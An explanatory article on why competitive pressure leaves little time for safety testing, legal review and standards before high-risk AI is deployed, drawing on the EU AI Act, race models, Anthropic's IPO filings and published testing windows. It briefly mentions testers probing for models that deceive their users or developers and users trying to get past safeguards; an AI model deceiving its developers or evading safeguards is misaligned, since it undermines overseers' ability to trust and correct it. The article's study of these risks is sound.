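# Why fast AI deployment leaves little time for safety testing, legal review and standards

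## What checks does a high-risk AI system face before it is used?

Deploying an AI system means making it available for use, whether by the public, an army or the staff of the company that built it. A system is high-risk if its failure could cause serious harm, such as a wrong medical decision or an attack on the wrong target. The developer's own testers, outside laboratories, regulators and military lawyers may check such a system before it is deployed. These checks take time, and because companies compete for customers and states compete for military advantage, a rival may get ahead in the meantime. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about how much checking time this competition removes and what harm follows.

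The checks on a high-risk AI system, often all called "regulation", are of four kinds: safety testing, legal review, technical standards and treaties. In safety testing, the developer or an outsider runs the system and records what it does. In legal review, a state's lawyers assess whether the law allows the state to use the system, and a system that passes every safety test can still fail this review. A technical standard is a written specification, for example of how to measure error rates or keep logs, that engineers agree on in a standards body so that everyone measures the same things. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that join it and affects companies only through the laws those states then pass.

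Suppose a company has just trained a general-purpose model, one that can write, read images, answer questions and do many other tasks. Three customers in the European Union are waiting for it. A hospital wants help deciding which patients qualify for a treatment, a bank wants to score loan applicants, and an army wants to pick out targets in drone footage. The EU is a useful example because its AI Act, in force since 2024, covers many such uses in a single law.

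### From the end of training to release

On the day training ends, only the developer can check the model. Its staff run a pre-deployment evaluation to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it behaves as intended, and whether its safeguards hold against users who try to get round them. The testers can advise against release, but the company's management decides. Leading developers have tied that decision to internal capability thresholds, according to Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. However, a company can change the thresholds it sets for itself.

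The law requires some of this testing for the largest models. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, which answers common questions about the EU AI Act, explains that the Act presumes a "systemic risk" in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not cover research and development before release.

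Outside testers come next, if the company invites them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed how these third-party evaluators worked at the end of 2025. Most had only the access that ordinary users have. A few, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, had earlier or deeper access, and their tests found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But participation was voluntary, the contracts were private, and the developer had a large say in when the tests took place, what they covered and what was made public. Evaluators could warn the company about a model but could not block its release. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, but they concede that the upper two levels are not yet feasible.

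The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has stronger powers. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model itself. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this sequence. The office can also impose fines. Under the law's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and it can make commitments the provider offers legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. These powers do not amount to premarket approval, which would require a regulator's agreement before a product could be sold, so our imagined company can release its model on the day it chooses and the AI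 Office may begin asking questions afterwards.

### The hospital, the bank and the army

The hospital buys an AI system, which the European Commission distinguishes from a model. A system adds an interface and whatever other parts make the model usable, and the rules on high-risk uses apply to the system. If a medical software firm builds the hospital's system on top of the model, that firm is the system's provider and has the main duties. The model's developer must give the firm technical information.

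Software that helps to decide who receives a treatment counts as high-risk under the Act. The provider cannot lawfully sell it until it passes a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. If the software is a medical device that already needs outside inspection under product law, an independent body does the assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which matters when the underlying model may change several times a year. The hospital must monitor the system for faults and assign a trained person to oversee it. A public hospital must also assess the effects on patients' fundamental rights before first use.

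Credit scoring is also on the high-risk list, with the same requirements, but here the provider assesses its own product. It may first try the system on real applicants who consent, for up to six months with a possible extension of six more. An authority has to approve the trial plan, but no answer within 30 days normally counts as approval. The bank must then assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the result to a national authority, but it does not need permission to start using the system. Applicants have a right to know that a system is involved and to ask for an explanation of the decision.

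Neither customer can rely on these high-risk duties yet. Lawmakers have moved the start date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, the checks come from older laws on medical devices and banking.

The army's system falls outside the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes the clause that exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and points out that national security can be hard to tell from ordinary public security. The lawmakers' reason, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that public international law already governs military matters. Apart from the army's own trials, the only other check is the Article 36 review, in which a state that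 has joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. The state carries out this review itself, so its defence ministry can reject the system but no outside body can. Even this review may not apply to a version of the model that only summarises intelligence reports, because that version may not count as a weapon.

### Before and after release, voluntary and binding

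Testers can only find the faults they think to look for, and some faults appear only when thousands of people use a system in ways nobody tried. The Act therefore requires providers to report serious incidents and correct faults after the sale, and it allows market surveillance authorities to investigate. Brundage and colleagues add that developers keep changing their systems, so an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

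Checks after release usually catch a fault only after it has reached someone. The available remedies also depend on who controls the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a hospital's access at once. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, other people may have copied them, and a recall will not reach the copies.

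Whether a check is compulsory depends little on when it happens. Outside testing before release has mostly been voluntary and conformity assessment is binding, but several instruments are voluntary and still carry legal weight. The main example is harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to match a law. Providers do not have to follow them, but a provider that follows one is presumed to have a product that meets the corresponding requirements, while a provider that does not must prove this another way. The code of practice for general-purpose models works similarly. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it and that Meta did not. Meta still has the duties that the code helps companies meet.

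Purely voluntary checks may also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks and careless developers do not. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem for audits.

### Two reasons why control comes late

Many of the checks above are new, and some are unfinished. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the general pattern the pacing problem, which he defines in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His fuller account is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), a chapter in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Legislators write rules for existing technology, and the rules stay the same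 while the technology changes. Meanwhile, the institutions have become slower, as legislatures deadlock, agencies must produce ever more analysis before they can issue a rule, and court cases last for years. As a result, some technologies are left with obsolete rules and others with none.

One of Marchant's cases shows how law can fall behind. In 1990 the US Congress graded states' duties by how far they exceeded the existing limit for ozone in the air, although the same statute required the environmental agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the grading no longer made sense. Most of the evidence that law lags consists of cases like this and statements by experts, and Marchant describes his own examples as anecdotal. They show that the problem occurs but are weak evidence of how common it is.

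EU lawmakers let the Commission change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament and designate smaller models as risky. These powers help when rules go out of date, but they do less to address slow institutions, and the harmonised standards for high-risk systems are late. Marchant's remedies include expiry dates for laws, compulsory periodic reviews and "soft law", meaning codes and standards that nobody is legally bound to follow. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant defends soft law as perhaps the worst form of governance "except for all the others". He thought it very unlikely that anyone would slow the technology instead, especially where it had economic or military value.

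Even a very fast legislature would face what David Collingridge, in *The social control of technology* (1980), called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this happens because people and institutions arrange their affairs around the technology, and some acquire an interest in keeping it. In the system's first month, our hospital could drop it in an afternoon, but would not know whether it misjudges, say, elderly patients. After five years the hospital may know, but have no staff left who remember how to do the work by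 hand.

Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily reverse once a mistake comes to light, rather than better forecasts. He warned that competition between firms or nations makes this harder, because everyone races along one path and stops looking at alternatives. Critics have objected that the split between "early" and "late" is too neat, since designers, users and regulators can influence a technology throughout its development. That is a fair point about AI, where developers revise models after release. It weakens Collingridge's dilemma but doesn't remove it, because a hospital that relies on a model still relies on it after a revision.

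If Collingridge is right, faster law would not be enough, because someone also has to learn about harms while the technology is still easy to change. Testing before release is one of the few ways to do that.

### Why a fixed release date squeezes the tests

Suppose the company has announced a 1 June launch for its model. It plans to finish training on 1 April, which leaves 61 days for the final evaluation. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date stays the same, the testers have 40 days. A delay at any earlier stage would also cut their time, because the final tests need a finished model and so come last.

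Testing gets cut partly because it comes last, but a company could cut a feature instead. Testing is also harder to schedule than building a feature, because testers cannot predict when a model will be safe. If they find no faults, either the model is sound or they have missed something. If they find one, engineers must fix it and the testers must start again on the repaired version, without knowing what they will find. More testing can therefore lengthen the schedule by an unknown amount, which gives a manager who has promised a date a motive to ask for less of it.

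Outsiders may also never learn that a developer skipped a test, whereas customers notice a missing feature on the first day. According to Dave and colleagues, buyers cannot directly assess a model's abilities and use published scores as a stand-in, while regulators depend on public signals, incident reports and audits. Neither group can easily reward a developer for the extra three weeks. Brundage and colleagues describe the result inside companies as a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams are pressed to narrow their scope or sign off early. They do not measure how often this happens, so the argument so far is about incentives.

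Developers can relieve the time pressure by testing unfinished versions while training continues. This finds some problems sooner, but the finished model may behave differently, so the tests that matter most for release still have to wait for it. A binding check has a greater effect because the provider can't skip it to save time. If the hospital's software needs a certificate under medical-device law, the provider can't sell it until the inspection is done. The general-purpose model that the software is built on needs no certificate, so the company can keep its release date by giving outside testers fewer days.

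## Why do competing developers cut review time?

The company with the June launch could delay it to give its testers the full 61 days. Its decision depends partly on its rivals, as a hypothetical example with two labs shows.

Suppose two labs are about to release similar models, and the one that wins the market gains 100. Each decides alone whether to test carefully or hurry. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a lab that hurries against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. Hurrying also raises the chance that the lab's model fails badly after release from 2% to 10%. A failure costs that lab 60 in lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, whether or not it won.

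A lab's expected earnings are its chance of winning times 100, minus its chance of failure times 60. If both labs are careful, each can expect to earn 50 − 1.2, or 48.8.

| | Rival tests carefully | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests carefully | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Lab hurries | 74 | 44 |

Hurrying earns a lab 25.2 more whatever its rival does, so both hurry. Each ends up with 44, which is 4.8 less than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when managers are not reckless and judge the risk correctly, and both labs would be better off under a rule that held them to the same testing time.

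The 60 covers only the lab's own losses. If a failure also did 1,000 worth of damage to patients and borrowers, both labs would still hurry, because neither includes that damage in its calculations.

The result depends on the numbers. Short testing raises a lab's chance of winning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30, and its chance of failure by 8 points. The added risk outweighs the gain only if the cost of failure is above 375, more than six times the figure in the example. Above that level, a lab does best by testing carefully, even against a rival that hurries. Careful testing is also the better choice if the cost of failure stays at 60 but hurrying adds less than 4.8 points to the chance of winning.

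The two labs could also promise each other to be careful, but each would gain 25.2 by breaking the promise. The other might never find out, because outsiders rarely learn when a developer skips a test.

### More teams and more information

Several labs are developing AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up, a situation that *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

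A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Trimming safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, which measures how much skill matters in the race. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the trim only adds risk. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if µ is at least en. Safety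 therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with µ because skimping on precautions gains little when skill decides the race.

"Racing to the Precipice" models AI teams that can get ahead by skipping safety precautions. Suppose capability can affect a team's position up to twice as much as skipping precautions, and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Two teams then take full precautions, but five teams face a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams consider a rival's win only half as bad as a disaster, the chance drops to 20%.

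Knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk. With two teams, the same µ and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. In the last case, the leader can see how far ahead it is and cuts safety just enough that catching up isn't worth the risk to the runner-up. If the lead is small, the leader cuts nearly all of its safety precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if µ is high, because a strong team is more likely to be among them.

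These results come from a mathematical model, without using data. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race in which only the winner's product can do harm, whereas several companies now sell frontier models at once and replace them every few months. The result on the number of teams holds in most versions of the model. The result on information is harder to apply, because the teams in the model choose once and never see how the others respond.

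### Racing in 18 months or waiting for 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds an economic model closer to today's industry. Gan studies how fast labs develop new AI models, not how many days they test each one. The two are connected because slower development leaves researchers more time to understand each model before the next arrives.

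In Gan's model, labs own compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and divide it between serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. At full speed, they put 50% into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Compute doubles every six months. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

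During this period, a catastrophe can happen in two ways. A model already in use may cause one, and every month of use adds to this risk, which Gan calls state hazard. A lab may also cause one by training a more capable model that behaves in ways nobody foresaw. Gan calls this risk step hazard, and every gain in capability adds to it. Safety research lowers both risks. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

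Slowing down therefore means the labs spend more months with dangerous systems in use but know more about safety at each stage. In this model, if safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only add exposure to the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of the period. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, up from a third if all three were level. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything, but a lab that speeds up weighs only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan calls the part that it ignores the hazard externality.

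The comparison case is a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, at the level that earns the labs the most jointly. (Whether that level would also be best for everyone else is a separate matter.) Gan's main results are these:

| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
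| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These inputs are scenario assumptions, and Gan states that they are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the real risk of catastrophe. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

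A moderate slowdown achieves little, which explains the 0.06%. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period only from 18 to 22.1 months, because compute keeps growing and extra research has diminishing returns. To gain years, the labs would have to nearly stop research and rely on compute growth for progress.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

Gan measures a lab's impatience by how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, before the lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, the monthly rate at which the labs discount future income. A racing lab requires 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 comes from discounting, 0.005 from the hazard externality and 0.075 from the contest.

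By that measure the contest explains nearly everything, but the chance of catastrophe is a more important measure, and the contest's share of it depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the damage gives three times the weight, relative to the damage, to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

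Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Removing the contest then closes 69% of the gap if it is removed before the externality and 20% if it is removed after, an average of 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause.

The contest's large role is also partly circular, because Gan fixed the 50% research share in advance and then chose the contest strength that would lead racing labs to pick it. The model does show that, given the assumed danger, discounting and the externality alone could not have produced that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, they could have, and the contest is not needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, but those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the matching figure for this model should be higher.

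Gan lists further limits of the model. In the model, labs keep the same research share throughout, cannot move effort into safety on their own and get no value from serving customers in the meantime. Compute grows at a fixed rate, and more compute does not help safety researchers learn faster. The model leaves out what foreign rivals would do with shared findings. The computer checks confirm that the reported outcomes are equilibria but don't rule out others.

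### One careful lab and a voluntary accord

If one of the three labs alone slows to the research share that a common rule would set, its rivals cut their own share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring. If a lab slows slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's value, and they speed up if the prize is small enough.

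Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies voluntarily accepted safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model the labs keep racing. It could still reduce risk by making labs put more compute into safety, but faster capability research would offset some of the benefit. If every lab put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same share of compute for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, including whether auditors would catch a dangerous model that the company had missed.

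In the model, the only other arrangement that slows labs to the pace they would keep under a common rule is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. Each lab's research would then advance the whole industry, so no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, which restores some of the competition.

This can be consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that more information meant more danger. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a lab a reason to hurry, but a lab that shares all its findings has no lead to defend. Gan cites a 2026 model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities also make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace.

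### Investors and computing bills

Both models treat a lab as one decision-maker. In a real company, the people who want more testing have to persuade those responsible for revenue. Anthropic's 2026 share sale shows some of the obstacles they face, because US law requires a company to describe its risks to investors.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, puts the company's expected spending on computing infrastructure at $518 billion or more over a decade. For about 80% of that, Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay regardless of use. The contracts include $111.1 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, and Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less than it agreed to. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* gives a later figure of nearly $900 billion. Such totals are hard to compare, and IBTimes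 UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that an $807 billion estimate mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

The fixed part of the $518 billion comes to about $3.5 billion a month if spread evenly over ten years. A month of extra testing would not waste that money, since the chips could keep running older models, but older models sell less well. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Customers therefore move to new models quickly, but the figure doesn't measure how many would leave if a model came a month late.

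Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled staff, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In a sample week in July, 6% of its research and development compute went to safety. Gan's full-speed labs give it 9%, on a roughly comparable basis. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence that testing has already suffered, but better evidence that management sees the incentive to cut it.

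Investors have shown some interest in how quickly AI companies release products. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion by its public filing in October, as growth slowed and AI prices collapsed. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other AI leaders in calling for a slowdown, and ten days later the company released its most powerful model to date, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) presents the release as a move to counter OpenAI's momentum before the share sale. That motive is a reporter's interpretation, but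 it fits the two-lab example, in which a lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still hurry.

Several facts suggest that Anthropic can resist pressure to release quickly. Its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on key matters and have warned shareholders that they may take decisions against the company's financial interests. It also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* treats as a sign of strength. A firm with that much money can afford a late release. Anthropic priced its shares for public sale only on 18 November 2026, so there is little record yet of how its new shareholders react to delays.

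### How hurried testing becomes normal

In the two-lab example, both labs know that hurrying raises the risk of failure from 2% to 10%. In practice they have to guess the risk, and their guess may drift. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this kind of drift at NASA when she studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 and killed its seven crew. Engineers had recorded erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets for years, and after each safe flight the erosion looked more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters warned that the cold could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. By then the burden of proof had shifted to the people urging caution, who had to show that the launch was unsafe.

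Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which people depart from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new rule. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift because of pressure to ship and false assurance from past success. They add that warnings get lost between departments, and that outside oversight weakens as regulators grow close to the firms they check, as happened with Boeing.

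The June launch shows how this could work. Suppose the testers get 40 days instead of 61 and nothing goes wrong. At the next release, 40 days is the usual period, and anyone who wants 61 has to justify it. If each hurried release has a 10% chance of failure, a lab has a 59% chance of getting through five of them without one. Its managers could then honestly believe that short testing is safe.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found this kind of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But they chose their own cases, including *Challenger*, because investigators had documented those disasters thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They concede that for AI companies, "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have publicly resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but companies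 might also rewrite their policies because they are learning from experience. AI developers also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA did.

One proposed test is to look at when companies change their policies and in which direction. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings. If standards are drifting, the changes should follow rivals' releases and make the policies more permissive over time. Researchers could check this because the policies and their revisions are public.

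### What rewards a careful lab?

The account so far could be wrong if carelessness hurts a lab more than the models assume, or if speed helps it less. Customers could cause either. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has said that businesses want models they can control and understand. This is a company's claim about its own market, and buyers who cannot assess a model's safety directly have trouble acting on that preference. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, and two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. They could leave after a safety failure, but they could just as easily leave for a rival's newer model, and the revenue figures above suggest that new models do attract them.

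The evidence on reputation is mostly opinion. Morningstar's analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, which gives the company more to lose from a scandal than a rival that made few safety promises. In the example, that would raise the loss from failure above 60 for the careful lab only. That lab would then have to accept a 20% chance of winning, which it would do only if its loss from failure were above 375.

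Liability changes a lab's calculation in the same way and could apply to every lab. Anthropic took the threat seriously enough to tell investors that people harmed by its models could sue it and that it might be unable to insure itself adequately. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so if the lab in the example is worth 200, no court can make it lose 375. Liability should therefore work better against ordinary failures, such as a credit-scoring error, than against the catastrophes in Gan's model, where the labs already stand to lose everything and race anyway.

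Anthropic's answer is what it calls a race to the top, in which a leading lab adopts good safety practices and its rivals feel pressure to match them. The lab has to be among the leaders for this to work. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports the company's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models. But in Gan's scenario, going from two racing labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so a third lab's example would have to reduce the risk a lot to make up for its joining the race.

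The best evidence for this idea is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which promised stronger safeguards for stronger models. Other leading companies then published similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The timing suggests that they were copying Anthropic, although they may have had their own reasons. Obsolete also found that Anthropic had dropped part of its promise. The 2023 policy committed the company to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without having defined those warning signs. Anthropic replied that it had reorganised the levels in October 2024 and that its current policy did include general thresholds for the fourth. Because the change came months before the release,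 it was probably not a last-minute concession to a deadline, but competition may still have been a cause.

Rivals may also find it easier to copy a written policy than a delay. A policy costs little and can attract customers, while three more weeks of testing reduces revenue and, in the two-lab example, lowers the chance of winning by 30 percentage points.

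## How long do AI safety testers get?

The two-lab example assumes that a lab can get ahead by hurrying its tests. The best-known evidence that a real company has done this is an April 2025 Financial Times report about OpenAI. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, safety testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only days with its newer models. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A team with one week would probably have missed them.

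The newspaper relied on unnamed testers, who may want more time than a neutral observer would give them, but few other people could know how much time they had. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for measuring and containing dangerous abilities. The framework sets out what OpenAI tests for, but the complaint was about how many days the testers had.

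Testers were still complaining in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap kept them from running large tests before release. Testing had also become more expensive, because bigger tests use more computing power. Axios does not name the companies or count the testers, so published documents are a better guide to how common such short windows are.

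### What companies and testers have disclosed

Companies usually publish a system card with each new frontier model, describing the model's abilities and the tests they ran. Some cards include how long outside testers had. These testers include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work without human help, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their users or developers. Others are SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models can help with biological weapons, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

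miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the durations in these cards and in the testers' own reports, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the result. The table combines that list with OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the report by METR (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol. A dash means that miclchen does not identify the version.

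| Model and release | Tester | Time with the model | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | Earlier versions; OpenAI also supplied release candidates |
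| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most | Early version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Final version |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | – |
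| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two successive versions |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final version |

Every testing window with a stated length is shorter than 20 working days, or four weeks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as the appropriate minimum for most serious risks, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Testers may have had less working time than the table shows, because access can begin days before the work does. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

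### Has testing time fallen?

The table shows no steady fall in testing time in 2025 and 2026. METR had about a week with the models of early 2025 and two weeks or more with o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had seven days at most, then eight days, then three working days, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

The fall in testing time is clearer if the comparison starts earlier. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release. miclchen estimates that outside testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. But those were long programmes with many testers during development, whereas most of the later figures describe one organisation's access to a nearly finished model. The contrast between six months and a few days may also mix these two kinds of testing. Outside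 testers probably do get less time than in 2023, but these figures don't show how much less.

OpenAI, however, wrote that GPT-5.6 had its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general release, with both human testers and large-scale automated tests. The evaluation could have been the most extensive in computing power used even if no outside tester got more days.

Companies rarely publish how long their own staff had for testing, although some of the complaints in April 2025 came from inside OpenAI. The record of outside testing is also limited. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations METR has done with developers since 2023, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. Companies have more reason to publish long testing windows than short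 ones, so the undisclosed windows may be shorter than the published ones, although Anthropic did publish the three-day window for Claude Opus 4.6.

### What testers do with the days

METR published a log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version on 4 November 2025 and sent OpenAI questions about the model and its training the next day. OpenAI supplied a newer version on 7 November, gave its most important answers on 10 November, and confirmed on 11 November that the newer version was final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

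Testers need suitable tasks before they can measure anything. METR uses software problems and rates each by how long it takes a skilled person, mostly by timing paid contractors. It uses a model's results to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Testers can prepare tasks before they get access, but a new model may then solve nearly all of them. Harder cybersecurity tests can require software flaws that nobody has published, and the head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Apollo decided against a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

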